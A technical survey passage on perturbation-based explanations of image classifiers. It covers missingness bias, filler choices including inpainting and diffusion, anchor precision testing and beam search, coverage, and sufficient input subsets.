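Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, propose MCal, a remedy that needs less computation. It corrects the network's logits, the raw scores that the software converts into probabilities, without changing the network. They observed a vision transformer that correctly labelled a brain scan "tumor" but switched to "healthy" when black patches covered irrelevant areas and left the tumour visible. Across many scans the errors tended towards "healthy", and a simple correction might fix errors that tend in one direction.

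MCal replaces z, the list of logits for an altered image, with Wz + b. For m classes, W is an m × m table of weights and b is a list of m constants. To fit them, the researchers ran the network on pairs of original and altered images, then adjusted W and b until the corrected output for each altered image matched the network's label for the original as closely as possible. Because the labels come from the network, the procedure needs no human labels. The fitting problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck in a false optimum, and fitting took seconds. The bias depends on how much of the image is missing, so they fitted a separate correction for each of 16 levels, from no patches covered to 15/16 of them.

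The measure of bias compares how often the network gave each label before and after covering. If p(c) is the share of original images with label c and q(c) the share of altered ones, the bias is the sum over all labels of q(c) × log(q(c)/p(c)), which is zero when the shares are identical. On one of three collections of medical images, MCal reduced the bias from 0.17 to 0.009. Filling with the average colour reduced it only to 0.097, and a transformer modified to ignore the covered patches reduced it only to 0.15, although that approach had worked very well on ImageNet. MCal also often beat retraining, but usually not when it used a single correction for all levels. It did not lower accuracy on the original images.

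A network could score zero on this measure and still get many individual images wrong. If covering changed ten tumours to "healthy" and ten healthy scans to "tumour", the share of scans given each label would stay the same. The researchers also report better LIME explanations for brain scans, meaning that the patches LIME ranked highest preserved more of the original confidence when everything else was black. But they had fitted the correction to restore the original label on partly black images, so some of that improvement was to be expected.

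Another problem is that MCal is fitted to predict the original label even when the black patches cover the tumour itself, in which case "tumor" is no longer the right answer for what remains. MCal uses only the logits and the share of patches covered, so two images that match on both get the same correction, even if one has its tumour covered and the other only background. It also can't recover information that the network has already lost, or remove clues that come from the outline of the covered area.

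The image tests used only medical scans with few classes. W and b contain 20 numbers for the four classes of brain scan, but would contain 1,001,000 for ImageNet. Sridhar and colleagues warn that with many classes the correction may fit its training examples without helping on new ones. They suggest adjusting each logit separately, which needs only 2,000 numbers for ImageNet, but then the correction cannot directly move score from "crossword puzzle" back to "flatworm". MCal also requires the logits, while an anchor search needs only the top label. After MCal is applied, LIME or an anchor explains the network together with its correction.

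### Another photograph as the filler

The anchor method uses none of these remedies. It leaves the network unchanged and covers the rest of the image with another photograph. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that this choice "makes for more robust explanations" than grey or dark patches, but they made the claim in half a sentence and did not support it with an experiment.

Photographs are presumably used as filler because a label should hold in many different surroundings. With grey filler, every test image has the same background, and the classifier may answer "zebra" only because nothing besides the stripes suggests a label. If it still answers "zebra" when the stripes appear against a street, a kitchen and a lake, that is stronger evidence that the stripes produce the label. Varied fillers also keep a single colour from determining the result, as black did for the grouse.

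The closest thing to a test is in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, which compared several kinds of reference image for integrated gradients on Inception V4. Across 1,000 photographs, using either other training photographs or random noise as the reference did better than most alternatives at finding the pixels whose removal lowered the score for the correct label. The authors declined to name a best choice because the test replaced pixels with a mean colour or blur, and so had the same problem as the methods being tested. Integrated gradients also fades from one picture to the other instead of pasting regions together, so the result is only weak evidence for using photographs as superpixel filler.

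A second photograph has contents of its own, which can affect the label. Suppose the anchor is a patch of beagle and the filler shows a poodle. If the network returns "poodle", this doesn't show that the beagle patch was inadequate, because the poodle may have been larger. ImageNet has so many dog breeds that about 12% of fillers drawn evenly from its classes would be pictures of dogs. If every one of them changed the label, the beagle patch could reach a precision of at most 88%. The program would then keep adding regions to the anchor to reach the usual 95%, only because of what was in the filler collection.

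A filler photograph can instead make the anchor look better than it is, because a beagle in the filler can preserve the label whatever the anchor contains. Pasting also creates seams where the two pictures meet, and these leave part of the kept region's outline visible. Neither Jain and colleagues nor Balasubramanian and Feizi used photographs as fillers, so we cannot tell from their results how strongly networks react to such seams.

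### Choosing and reporting the photographs

Neither of the papers that introduced anchors identifies the filler photographs, so nobody can repeat the zebra test exactly, and its 95% figure applies to an unknown set of photographs.

Today's software leaves the choice to the user. In Seldon's Alibi library, the *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_image* module finds image anchors, and users can supply filler photographs through its images_background setting. If they supply none, the program fills each region with its mean colour, the filler that hides the least. Another setting, p_sample, is the probability of replacing each region outside the anchor, and its default is 0.5. With 15 regions and an anchor of three, an average of six of the other twelve therefore still show the original photograph, and all twelve are replaced in only about one altered image in 4,096. Ribeiro and colleagues describe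 pasting the other photograph over all the remaining regions, which is a much harder test. An "anchor with 95% precision" therefore means something very different under Alibi's default settings than it does in the 2018 paper. Only p_sample = 1 with a collection of photographs comes close to the published description.

The collection can reasonably start with a random sample of the kind of images the classifier will be used on. For a network that sorts scanned invoices, these would be other scans. The user should then run the classifier on each filler alone and remove any that already receive the label under study. Checking the official labels is not enough, because they can be wrong or omit a second object, as Volkov and colleagues found in ImageNet.

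It is harder to decide whether to keep photographs of similar things, such as other dogs when the image shows a beagle. Keeping them tests whether the anchor distinguishes a beagle from other breeds, while excluding them tests whether it is enough to identify a beagle when no other dog is present. Both tests are legitimate, but they usually give different anchors, so anyone reporting the result should state which one they used.

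The collection also needs to be large. If one photograph out of ten always changes the label, precision can't exceed 90%, and no small anchor can pass a 95% test. The same photograph in a collection of 200 lowers precision by only half a percentage point.

A published anchor should come with the source and number of the filler photographs, the rule for excluding some of them, the probability of replacement and the random seed. Recording the labels given to the failed images is just as useful. If a composite of a beagle patch and a kitchen is labelled "microwave", and the kitchen alone was also labelled "microwave", the kitchen photograph probably determined the label. If the composite is labelled "jigsaw puzzle", the seams are the likelier cause. Alibi stores up to ten failed examples for each anchor by default, which is enough for a first look. Running the search again with plain grey also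 takes little compute, and regions that appear in both anchors depend less on the choice of filler.

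## Filling the rest with generated content

A generative model can fill the removed regions with new content that fits the rest of the photograph, a technique called inpainting. If a program removes a dog from a lawn, filling the gap with a flat colour leaves a dog-shaped patch, while a good inpainting model fills it with grass.

Using generated content changes only the step of a superpixel method that fills in the removed pixels. An inpainting model receives the photograph and a mask marking those pixels, then returns a complete picture for the classifier to label.

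Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, defined a classifier's output without a region as an average over everything the region might have contained:

p(label | v) = Σ p(h | v) × p(label | v, h)

Here v is the visible part of the picture, h is one possible content of the hidden part, and the sum runs over every possible h. The first factor is the probability of h given v, and the second is the classifier's output for the completed picture. Suppose a hidden patch of lawn would show grass nine times out of ten and a ball otherwise, and the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.2 with the grass and 0.5 with the ball. Its output without the patch is then 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.23. Using grey filler amounts to giving a grey patch a probability of 1. No program can list everything a patch might contain, but an inpainting model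 can generate plausible examples to average over.

### FIDO and LIME-G

An older method, Prediction Difference Analysis, averaged over the likely contents of one patch at a time. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, this requires a model of how likely those contents are. Chang and colleagues used a neural inpainting model, DeepFill, for this. Their method, FIDO, looks for the smallest set of pixels that preserves the label when DeepFill fills in the rest. It needs the classifier's gradients, so it does not work on black-box classifiers, and it took about a minute per image.

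To score FIDO, Chang and colleagues cropped each photograph to the smallest rectangle around the highlighted pixels, enlarged the crop and ran the classifier on it. This test, called the saliency metric, has the advantage of using no filler. The score is log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p), where a is the share of the image inside the rectangle and p is the probability the classifier gives the label. A lower score is better because it means a small piece of the photograph was enough for a confident prediction. FIDO scored −0.02 with DeepFill and between 0.73 and 0.84 with mean colour, blur or noise. However, DeepFill gave the worst results of the six fillers tested when FIDO was used to locate the labelled object. They had not expected good results on that test, since FIDO selects a few informative pixels and the official boxes surround whole objects.

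In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen put DeepFill inside LIME and called the result LIME-G. They first checked how well different fillers remove an object. They covered the bird in 1,000 photographs and ran Inception V3, which had classified 92.3% of the originals correctly. It still gave the correct label for 26.4% of the images with blur, 13.3% with grey, 8.9% with inpainting and 4.4% with random noise. Noise was therefore more effective than inpainting by this measure, but part of the drop with noise may come from missingness bias rather than cleaner removal of the bird.

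In one photograph of a kuvasz, a white dog, grey filler kept the probability of "kuvasz" close to zero whichever regions it covered, so the altered images gave LIME almost no information about which regions mattered. With inpainting, the probability often stayed high until the dog's eye was removed. Across 1,000 images, LIME-G's explanations also varied less than LIME's from one random batch of altered images to the next. But LIME-G was only about as good as LIME on the saliency metric.

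### LaMa inside LIME

Lindl and colleagues replaced DeepFill with LaMa, a newer inpainting model designed for large holes, and named their version LILI. LaMa is small by current standards, with 27 million parameters, and fast enough to fill the 1,000 altered images that LIME uses for one explanation. They compared LILI with ordinary LIME and their own implementation of LIME-G, always explaining Inception V3's top label. The saliency, stability and timing tests each used 100 ImageNet photographs.

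| | LIME, mean colour | LIME-G, DeepFill | LILI, LaMa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from real images (FID, lower is better) | 30.5 | 56.5 | 6.7 |
| Saliency metric (lower is better) | −1.63 | −1.64 | −1.77 |
| Agreement between repeated runs (higher is better) | 0.889 | 0.723 | 0.852 |
| Seconds per explanation | 4.4 | 8.7 | 12.1 |

To compute the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), Lindl and colleagues ran 10,000 real photographs and 50,000 altered ones through Inception V3 and recorded 2,048 numbers for each image from a late layer. FID compares the averages of these numbers in the two sets and how the numbers vary together. By this measure, LaMa's images were by far the closest to real ones. DeepFill's were further from real ones than images with flat patches were, so using a generative model does not by itself make the altered images realistic.

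The FID features come from the same kind of network that the researchers were explaining. That is reasonable for judging whether the images are out-of-distribution for Inception V3, but the result may not hold for a transformer or a human viewer. FID also improves when a filler restores the content that was supposed to be removed. The altered images came from the same 10,000 photographs that served as the reference, so an inpainting model that redrew every missing region perfectly would get the best possible score, zero, even though its unchanged images would be useless for an explanation.

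LILI's saliency scores were slightly better than LIME's. Its best average was −1.82, after the researchers widened the masks by three pixels. The gap of 0.19 from LIME corresponds to a rectangle about 17% smaller at the same probability. Scores varied between photographs by far more than 0.19.

One of their examples supports inpainting more clearly than the averages do. In a photograph labelled "Band Aid", LILI ranked the plaster first, while LIME failed to do so with any of eight simple fillers, including black, the region's mean colour and colours taken from its neighbours.

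To test stability, Lindl and colleagues explained each photograph ten times with the same superpixels and measured how well the rankings of the top ten regions agreed. LIME did slightly better than LILI and much better than LIME-G, whereas Agarwal and Nguyen had found LIME-G more stable than LIME. Several differences between the two tests could explain this. For ordinary LIME, Agarwal and Nguyen used grey filler, while Lindl and colleagues used the mean colour. Agarwal and Nguyen also used half as many altered images and a ResNet-50, and Lindl and colleagues widened the masks for both generative methods by five pixels.

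They suggest that generated filler is inherently less consistent, because its content depends on which other regions are missing. LIME always paints a given region in the same average colour. If half of a dog is hidden, LaMa might paint it back in when the other half is visible, but paint grass when both halves are hidden. Grass is the desired result when an object spans two superpixels, but because the filler changes, the region's effect varies between altered images in a way that LIME's linear model can't represent.

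### Leftover edges

LaMa can also redraw an object that was supposed to be removed completely. In one photograph, the mask covered three rose hips except for thin slivers, because quickshift's boundaries did not follow the fruit exactly. LaMa reconstructed the rose hips from these slivers, and the altered picture closely resembled the original. LIME would treat such an image as evidence that the region doesn't matter, even though the object is still visible.

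Lindl and colleagues solved this by widening every mask by a set number of pixels. With the slivers hidden, LaMa painted background instead. In their examples, widening the mask by eight pixels removed objects that had remained with the original mask, and the classifier's confidence fell sharply.

The wider masks overlap neighbouring regions. If the program keeps a square superpixel of 40 × 40 pixels and removes everything around it, widening the surrounding masks by eight pixels cuts a strip from all four sides and leaves a 24 × 24 square, or 36% of the region. Widening them by three pixels leaves 72%. LIME still records the region as visible, so some of the region's effect is counted in its neighbours' scores. Lindl and colleagues suspect that this overlap contributes to LILI's lower stability. They also found no single best width. On the saliency metric, LILI did best with three pixels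 and worst with eight, while LIME-G did best with eight.

This trade-off would affect anchors more than LIME, because an anchor typically keeps a few regions and removes everything around them. If the removed area isn't widened, slivers of the removed regions remain next to the anchor and can help the inpainting model restore those regions. Widening it cuts into the anchor, so the classifier receives less of the anchor than the explanation displays. Anyone reporting such an anchor should show the pixels that were left.

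### Diffusion models and drone photographs of seals

Diffusion models generate a picture by starting from noise and removing it in many steps, usually guided by a text prompt. Lindl and colleagues acknowledged that diffusion models produce better fills than LaMa, but considered them too slow for 1,000 images per explanation. Researchers have mostly used them for a small number of deliberate edits instead.

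Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, studied a version of the YOLOv9 detector that finds harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska. A detector draws boxes around objects instead of labelling the whole image. This one found a seal with a confidence of at least 0.40 in 44 of 76 test images. The researchers outlined the seals with Segment Anything and edited the images with the diffusion model Stable Diffusion. They had also tried LaMa, which worked well in LILI but often gave unrealistic or incomplete fills on these photographs.

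The first test replaced the seals with ice or water. The detector then found no seals in 36 of the 44 images, and its average confidence fell from 0.70 to 0.11, counting images without detections as zero. This is good evidence that the detector responds to the seals rather than the ice around them.

Next, they asked Stable Diffusion to paint boats where the seals had been. It produced a convincing boat in only 20 images, and the detector labelled 10 of those as seals. This would be useful to someone counting seals, since it identifies a likely source of false alarms and a type of photograph to add to the training data. In one case, however, the detector found nothing in one fill but found a seal, with 0.45 confidence, in another very similar one. A single generated image is therefore weak evidence. These researchers fixed the random seed, which makes the result repeatable, but other seeds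 could still give different results.

Their last test comes closest to an anchor. They kept the seals and pasted them onto 15 generated backgrounds, including a beach, a desert and an office. The detector still reported a seal in 94% of the 660 composite images. It did worst on beaches, detecting no seal in 32% of the beach images. But the 94% includes every image with at least one detection anywhere, and the detector also labelled clouds and studio objects as seals, so some images may have been counted because of something in the background.

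Aghakishiyeva and colleagues describe the edited images as in-distribution, and *Explainable AI for Biodiversity Monitoring and Ecological Image Analysis* (2026) repeats this description in its later discussion of the seal study. The description is plausible when a patch of ice replaces a seal, but it can't be right for a harbour seal in an office, even a photorealistic one. The researchers themselves call such backgrounds ecologically implausible and advise caution in interpreting them.

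Removing the seals took about 4.5 seconds per image, or 3 seconds with plain boxes instead of exact outlines. At 3 seconds each, LIME's 1,000 altered images would take 50 minutes.

### Anchors with generated surroundings

Inpainting models usually learn to fill a hole in an otherwise complete picture. For an anchor, however, the program keeps only a small piece of an object, and the model has to generate the rest. Agarwal and Nguyen compared the two tasks on 50 photographs of birds. DeepFill produced realistic scenery when they removed the bird, but it painted feathers and beaks into the background when they removed the scenery instead. A stray beak might itself cause a classifier to predict "goldfinch", which would make the kept region seem more sufficient than it is.

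FIDO sets the same difficult task of preserving a label, which Chang and colleagues chose to avoid artifacts. A search for the smallest change that destroys a label succeeds if the network switches to any of the other 999 labels, so it tends to find odd artifacts that make the network misclassify the image. Such artifacts are less likely to preserve one particular label. Agarwal and Nguyen nevertheless got better explanations by searching for changes that destroy the label when they used DeepFill as the filler.

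A modern diffusion model does not entirely solve the problem. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, used Stable Diffusion to repaint the patches that an explanation ranked highest, with the classifier's second choice of label as the prompt. If those patches really supported the first label, the prediction should switch to the second. They never repainted more than half of an image, because beyond that Stable Diffusion often just added another object. They also had to leave out ImageNet classes that it could not paint reliably, which was a particular problem for closely related kinds of animal.

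In *GANchors*, David, Keane and Noh (2019) used a GAN to fill the area outside an image anchor. They objected to the original method of pasting the anchor onto another photograph because the combination may not resemble any real image, even if both parts come from real images. A GAN's generator turns a list of random numbers z into a picture G(z). Their program starts with random values of z and adjusts them until G(z) closely matches the anchor in the area the anchor covers. It then pastes the original anchor over the generated picture and gives the result to the classifier.

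Different starting values usually produce different pictures. This variation is essential for an anchor because precision is a share of altered images, so the program needs many fillers for the same kept regions. LaMa returns only one picture for a given photograph and mask. With LaMa, if the program always removed everything outside the anchor, as Ribeiro and colleagues describe, all the altered images would be identical and the precision could only be 0% or 100%.

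David and colleagues timed the search for an anchor on handwritten digits divided into 15 regions. It took 0.08 minutes with pasted images and 35 minutes with the first version of their method. Adding a second network that suggested good starting values cut the 35 minutes to 1.6. They report that generated fillers can give smaller anchors with higher precision on digits and faces.

The higher precision doesn't show that these anchors describe the classifier better, because an easier test would be expected to raise precision anyway. A generated picture that has to match most of the strokes of a 7 will often be a 7, and any competent classifier will label it as one. No later study appears to have repeated the experiment with ImageNet photographs and a diffusion model.

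### The dispute over realism

Even a perfect inpainting model would not resolve the disagreement about what an explanation is for. Realistic fillers test how a network behaves on images it is likely to receive, while unrealistic fillers test what function it computes, including its output for images that nobody would photograph.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) examined this choice with linear models and tables of data. To score a feature, a program must fill in values for the features it treats as unknown. It can draw values that are likely given the known features, which is what inpainting tries to do, or ignore the known features, which is closer to pasting in a random photograph. The second method can produce impossible cases, such as a very heavy person with a tiny waist.

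In one test, a model predicted deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, but not from body mass index (BMI). Drawing values independently gave BMI no credit, while drawing likely values gave it some, because BMI is correlated with features that the model did use.

Inpainting can cause the same error in a photograph. Suppose a network recognises dogs by their faces alone. If the program hides the face and keeps the body, the inpainting model will probably paint a new face, and the network will return "dog". The explanation then marks the body as important, although the network doesn't use it. This may have happened when FIDO was applied to a photograph of a tench, a kind of fish, and highlighted part of the net around it. Chang and colleagues suggest that the classifier was using the net as context, but the net may instead have helped DeepFill to paint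 something fishlike.

Chen and colleagues concluded that the choice between independent and likely values depends on the application. For people refused a loan, independent values identified the changes that would most improve the model's assessment. In a simulated drug study, the aim was to learn about biology rather than about one model, and likely values found more of the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that determined the response to the drug. They considered independent values better for most explanations of models.

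The problem is worst for anchors. One network might need only a dog's face to predict "dog", while another needs both the face and the body. If the inpainting model always paints a body below the face, both networks will predict "dog" every time, and the face will be an anchor with 100% precision for both. Sampling more images from the inpainting model can't reveal the difference between the networks, but pasting the face onto street scenes could.

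Defenders of realistic images can reply that training adjusts a network's outputs only for images like those in the training set, and the street scenes are not like them. Chang and colleagues describe a network's behaviour on such unfamiliar images as "ill-defined". If the label changes, the cause might be the missing body, a seam or a bus. The difference between the two networks also has no practical consequence if every photograph the network will process shows the whole dog.

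That last point is weaker than it seems, because real dogs look over fences and out of car windows with their bodies hidden. A better defense of realistic images is that a generator that always paints a body is not realistic enough. One that sometimes painted a fence could expose the face-and-body network without producing any impossible images. But if only 2% of the generated images hid the body, the network would still keep the label in the other 98% and pass the usual 95% precision test. A user who looked only at the precision would miss the evidence in the few images where the label changed.

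The best argument for using unrealistic images is that a network is a fixed function with a definite output for every image, including those no one would photograph. Testing whether the network needs a dog's body to recognize the dog requires images without the body. If the network fails to recognize the dog's face pasted into street scenes, the cause could be the seams or the buses in the scene rather than the missing body. A diffusion model can help check this by generating pictures of the same dog looking over a wall. If the network still returns "dog" for those, the pasting probably caused the failure, but if its label changes there too, it is more likely to need the body.

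## Searching for a set of regions that is enough

After choosing the regions and the filler, a program has to find which regions to keep. Judging one set can take hundreds of altered images, so testing every possible set of even 15 regions would take millions of queries to the classifier. Anchor software instead builds up a few promising sets and stops testing each one when the evidence is clear enough.

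### The definition of an anchor

Let f(x) be the top label that the classifier gives the original photograph x, and let A be a set of its superpixels. The program draws altered images z from the perturbation distribution, on the condition that every region in A stays visible. The precision of A is the probability that such an image gets the original label:

prec(A) = P( f(z) = f(x), given that z keeps every region in A )

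Ribeiro and colleagues call A an anchor if its precision is at least τ, which they set to 0.95. Computing the precision exactly would mean running the classifier on every altered image the distribution could produce, so they settle for a statistical condition:

P( prec(A) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

The new symbol δ is the accepted risk of a mistake, set to 0.05 in the experiments. The risk arises because the program tests only some of the possible altered images, and these may keep the label unusually often. δ is easy to confuse with τ, which sets the share of altered images that must keep the label. A τ of 0.95 allows up to one in twenty to lose it. Neither number is a probability about photographs that someone might take.

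Many sets can meet this condition. The whole image always does, since keeping every region changes nothing, but that explains nothing either. Among the sets that pass, Ribeiro and colleagues prefer the one with the largest coverage, which is the probability that an image drawn without any condition happens to keep all of A:

cov(A) = P( z keeps every region in A )

Adding a region to a set can never raise its coverage, so this preference favours small sets.

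### Testing one candidate

Suppose that 196 of 200 altered images keep the label. The observed share is 98%, but the true precision could still be below 95%. To judge how likely that is, the program uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities p and q are:

KL(p, q) = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

KL(p, q) is zero when p equals q and grows as they move apart. In a simplified version of the test, a candidate passes when its observed share p is above τ and n × KL(p, τ) is greater than ln(1/δ), where n is the number of images drawn. With δ at 0.05, n × KL(p, τ) must exceed about 3.00.

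If 196 of 200 images match, KL(0.98, 0.95) is 0.0121, and multiplying by 200 gives 2.43. That is too low, so the program draws another hundred images. If 294 of the 300 images match, the value is 3.64 and the candidate passes, because the same 98% share is now based on more images.

The test is based on the Chernoff bound. If the true precision were only 95%, the probability of observing a share of p or higher in n samples would be at most e^(−n × KL(p, 0.95)). For 196 in 200, this limit is 8.8%, which exceeds the accepted risk of 5%. For 294 in 300, it is 2.6%.

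The closer a candidate is to the threshold, the more images the test needs:

| Observed share that keep the label | Draws needed to pass, approximately |
|---|---|
| 100% | 59 |
| 99% | 120 |
| 98% | 250 |
| 97% | 610 |
| 96% | 2,660 |

The bound applies to a single check after a fixed number of draws. A real search checks after every batch and tests many candidates, and each check is another chance for a bad candidate to pass by luck. Seldon's code for Alibi corrects for the number of candidates but, at this stage, not for repeated checks. If the search keeps B candidates at a time and the image has d regions, the code compares n × KL with ln((1 + (B − 1) × d)/δ). With 10 candidates and 15 regions, the value that n × KL must exceed rises from 3.00 to 7.91, and a candidate at 98% needs about 650 draws.

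In another respect, Alibi is more lenient than the 2018 paper. Seldon's documentation gives the same condition as the paper, but the code accepts a candidate if the observed share of matches is at least 95% and the lower confidence bound on the precision is above 90%. Under the default settings, 191 matches in 200 draws would pass, although n × KL(p, 0.95) is only 0.05. That result would be compatible with a true precision of 92%. Anyone who wants to claim 95% precision should therefore retest the finished anchor on a few hundred new altered images. This also removes the advantage a lucky candidate had during the search.

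### Building the anchor one region at a time

The program first checks whether the label stays the same with no regions protected (the empty set). If the empty set fails, the program tests each region on its own and picks the best one. It then tries adding each remaining region to that one, picks the best pair, and continues until a set passes the precision test.

The search can pick the best candidate without estimating every candidate accurately. Ribeiro and colleagues treat it as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown odds. Here each candidate set is a machine, each pull is one altered image that keeps the set, and a win is the classifier returning the original label. The aim is to find the set most likely to keep the original label, using as few altered images as possible.

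Ribeiro and colleagues use KL-LUCB, an algorithm from *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection* (Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan, 2013). It keeps an upper and a lower confidence bound on each candidate's precision, calculated with the same divergence as above. In each round it draws new images for only two candidates, the current leader and the rival with the highest upper bound. It stops when the rival's upper bound exceeds the leader's lower bound by no more than a tolerance ε, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.1.

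An invented example shows how this saves queries. Suppose there are 15 single-region candidates, and after 100 draws each, the classifier has kept its label 90 times with a patch of the dog's face, 70 times with an ear and 20 times with a patch of grass. The bounds in Alibi's code, with δ at 0.05, put the precision of the face at 67% or more, the ear at 89% or less and the grass at 45% or less. The program stops drawing images for the grass because its upper bound is below the face's lower bound. The ear could still be better than the face by 22 points, so the program draws more images for those two. If their shares stay the same, two more batches of 100 reduce that figure to 5 points, and the program chooses the face.

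With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen candidate's precision is within ε of the best available. Alibi calls this tolerance tau, although the paper uses τ for the precision threshold, and sets it to 0.15 by default. Alibi's worked example with a Persian cat, *Anchor explanations for ImageNet*, raises it to 0.25. At that tolerance, the search could choose a region that preserves the label 70% of the time over one that does so 95% of the time.

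Keeping only one set at each size also means that the program cannot undo a poor early choice. A region that looked best alone stays in the anchor even if later additions make it unnecessary. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore use beam search, which keeps the best B sets at each size and extends all of them. They set B to 10. With 15 regions, the program keeps the 10 best single regions and extends them to form 95 of the 105 possible pairs. Extending the ten best pairs gives at most 130 of the 455 possible sets of three. The search also drops any candidate whose coverage is no higher than that of the best anchor found so far, since adding regions can't increase coverage.

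Their searches on images, text and tables took between a few seconds and a few minutes. They did not study how the results depend on B, ε and δ. Beam search may also miss the smallest anchor, because the best set of three regions may contain no pair that ranked among the top ten.

A large anchor can also be a correct result. If the classifier barely preferred the original label, almost any change to the picture may change the label. In the 2018 paper, the anchor for a prediction of high income, made with probability 0.57, needed nine conditions. The guitar photograph from the LIME paper might behave similarly, since "electric guitar" only narrowly led "acoustic guitar". An anchor that covers most of such a picture indicates a close decision but gives little idea of which features the network used.

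### What coverage means for a photograph

Coverage makes most sense for tables of data. In an example from Alibi's documentation, the anchor for a prediction of low income consists of two facts about a person's marital status and family relationship. Its coverage is 0.13, meaning the rule applies to roughly 13% of the people in the sample. Ribeiro and colleagues also measured coverage on data the search had not used. For one model that predicts bad loans, an average anchor applied to 28.4% of new loans and matched the model's prediction for 99.3% of those.

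For a photograph, an anchor's coverage depends only on how many regions it contains and how likely the program is to keep each region. If the program keeps each region with probability one half, an anchor of three regions has coverage 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%, whether the regions show a beagle's face or grass, and whichever classifier is under study. Dividing the same area into six regions would lower the coverage to 1.6%, while keeping three regions but raising the probability to 0.8 would increase it to 51%. A coverage of 12.5% therefore does not mean that the anchor applies to one photograph in eight, or to any photograph other than the one being explained.

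Ribeiro and colleagues give no probability of keeping a region for images, so the 12.5% assumes Alibi's default. If their rule of replacing everything outside the anchor is taken literally, an image sampled without an anchor keeps no regions, so every anchor except the empty one has zero coverage. Alibi's code gives the same result if the user sets the probability of replacement to 1.

Maximising coverage therefore means finding the anchor with the fewest regions. It is no basis for choosing between two three-region anchors. But Alibi estimates coverage from 10,000 random patterns, so two such anchors might get estimates of 12.2% and 12.8% by chance. When a beam search finds both, the code returns the one with the higher estimate, even if the other has higher precision.

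For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues summarised a model by having a program choose anchors that together applied to as many cases as possible. For a model predicting whether released prisoners would be arrested again, a single random anchor covered 4.8% of cases on average, while ten well-chosen ones covered about half. Image anchors cannot summarise a classifier in this way because they lack real coverage, since an anchor from one photograph does not apply to the next. This follows from Ribeiro and colleagues' warning that their image explanations do not allow comparison across images. For example, a three-region anchor for a beagle and a five-region anchor for a zebra do not show that the network needs less evidence for beagles, because the segmentation may have cut the zebra into smaller pieces.

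### Replacing all the other regions or half of them

A candidate's precision also depends on whether the program replaces all the other regions, as in the anchor papers, or replaces each one with probability one half, as Alibi does by default. When it replaces them all, the altered images differ only in the filler photograph, which David and colleagues describe as a random test image.

In an extreme case, the choice between the two rules decides the result. Suppose a photograph has 15 regions, five of which make up a beagle's face. The network returns "beagle" if at least one of those five is visible, and the filler alone never makes it return "beagle".

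| Regions that the program always keeps | Precision, all others replaced | Precision, others replaced with probability one half |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 96.9% |
| One patch of grass | 0% | 96.9% |
| One patch of the face | 100% | 100% |

Under half replacement, the label disappears only if all five face regions are replaced at once, which has a probability of 1/32, or 3.1%. The empty set therefore has a precision of 96.9%, which makes it an anchor by the definition, and it has the largest possible coverage, 100%. According to Alibi's documentation, an empty anchor is a sign that the label does not depend on any particular set of features. That would be wrong for this network, which uses only the face. Under full replacement, the empty set has a precision of zero, and the search finds a patch of the face.

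Alibi's code would usually not return the empty set here, because it requires the empty set's lower bound itself to be above 95%, a stricter test than it applies to other candidates. With the default settings, at least 99 of the first 100 altered images must keep the label, which happens in about 18% of runs for this network. In the other runs, the search moves on to single regions. The patch of grass also has a precision of 96.9%, which is within the tolerance of the face's 100%, so the search could return grass without violating its guarantee.

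Half replacement does have an advantage when a network needs several regions together. Suppose a second network returns "beagle" only if all five face regions are visible.

| Face regions kept | Precision, all others replaced | Precision, others replaced with probability one half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 0% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 0% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 0% | 25% |
| 4 | 0% | 50% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

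Under full replacement, every candidate set scores zero until it contains all five face regions, so the program is in effect adding regions at random until it has four of them and can identify the fifth. If it keeps only one set at a time, it will end up with about 12 of the 15 regions on average. Under half replacement, each correct addition doubles the precision, which gives the program a basis for choosing. But the first two correct additions raise precision by less than the paper's tolerance of 10 points, so the program may still pick up an unnecessary region early on.

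A program can search with half the outside regions replaced, which gives the search more guidance. It can then replace all the outside regions as a harder test of the set it has found. In the first example, the patch of grass would fail that final test.

### Deleting regions instead of adding them

Starting from the whole image avoids a search with no early guidance. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) use this approach in *What made you do this?* to find sufficient input subsets, which are minimal sets of features that keep the classifier's probability for the label at or above a chosen threshold with everything else masked. This threshold applies to the classifier's confidence on one altered image, whereas the 95% for an anchor is a share of many altered images.

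Carter and colleagues fill in missing pixels with each pixel's average value over the dataset. Each set of features then has exactly one altered image, which can be tested with a single query. They also tried drawing the missing values at random from the data, which changed predictions by roughly the same amount. They chose the average because it takes less computation and always gives the same answer. Masking with zeros affected predictions more.

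Carter and colleagues use single pixels as the features of an image. Applied to superpixels, their procedure would run as follows.

1. Mask each region in turn, find the one whose loss lowers the probability least, and leave it masked.
2. Do the same with the regions that remain until none are left, and record the order.
3. Put regions back, starting with the last one removed, until the probability reaches the threshold. These regions form the first subset.
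4. Mask the first subset and search the rest of the image for another one. Stop when the remaining regions can no longer reach the threshold.

The deletion continues to the end because the probability can fall below the threshold and then rise back above it as more regions are removed. Stopping at the first drop could miss a smaller subset that is still enough.

For the network that needs the whole beagle face, the procedure removes the ten background regions first, since masking any part of the face would change the label. It then returns the five face regions as one subset. For the network that needs only one face region, it returns five subsets with one region each. Finding the first subset takes 15 + 14 + … + 1 = 120 queries, while an anchor search needs at least 59 draws for a single candidate to pass the simplified test.

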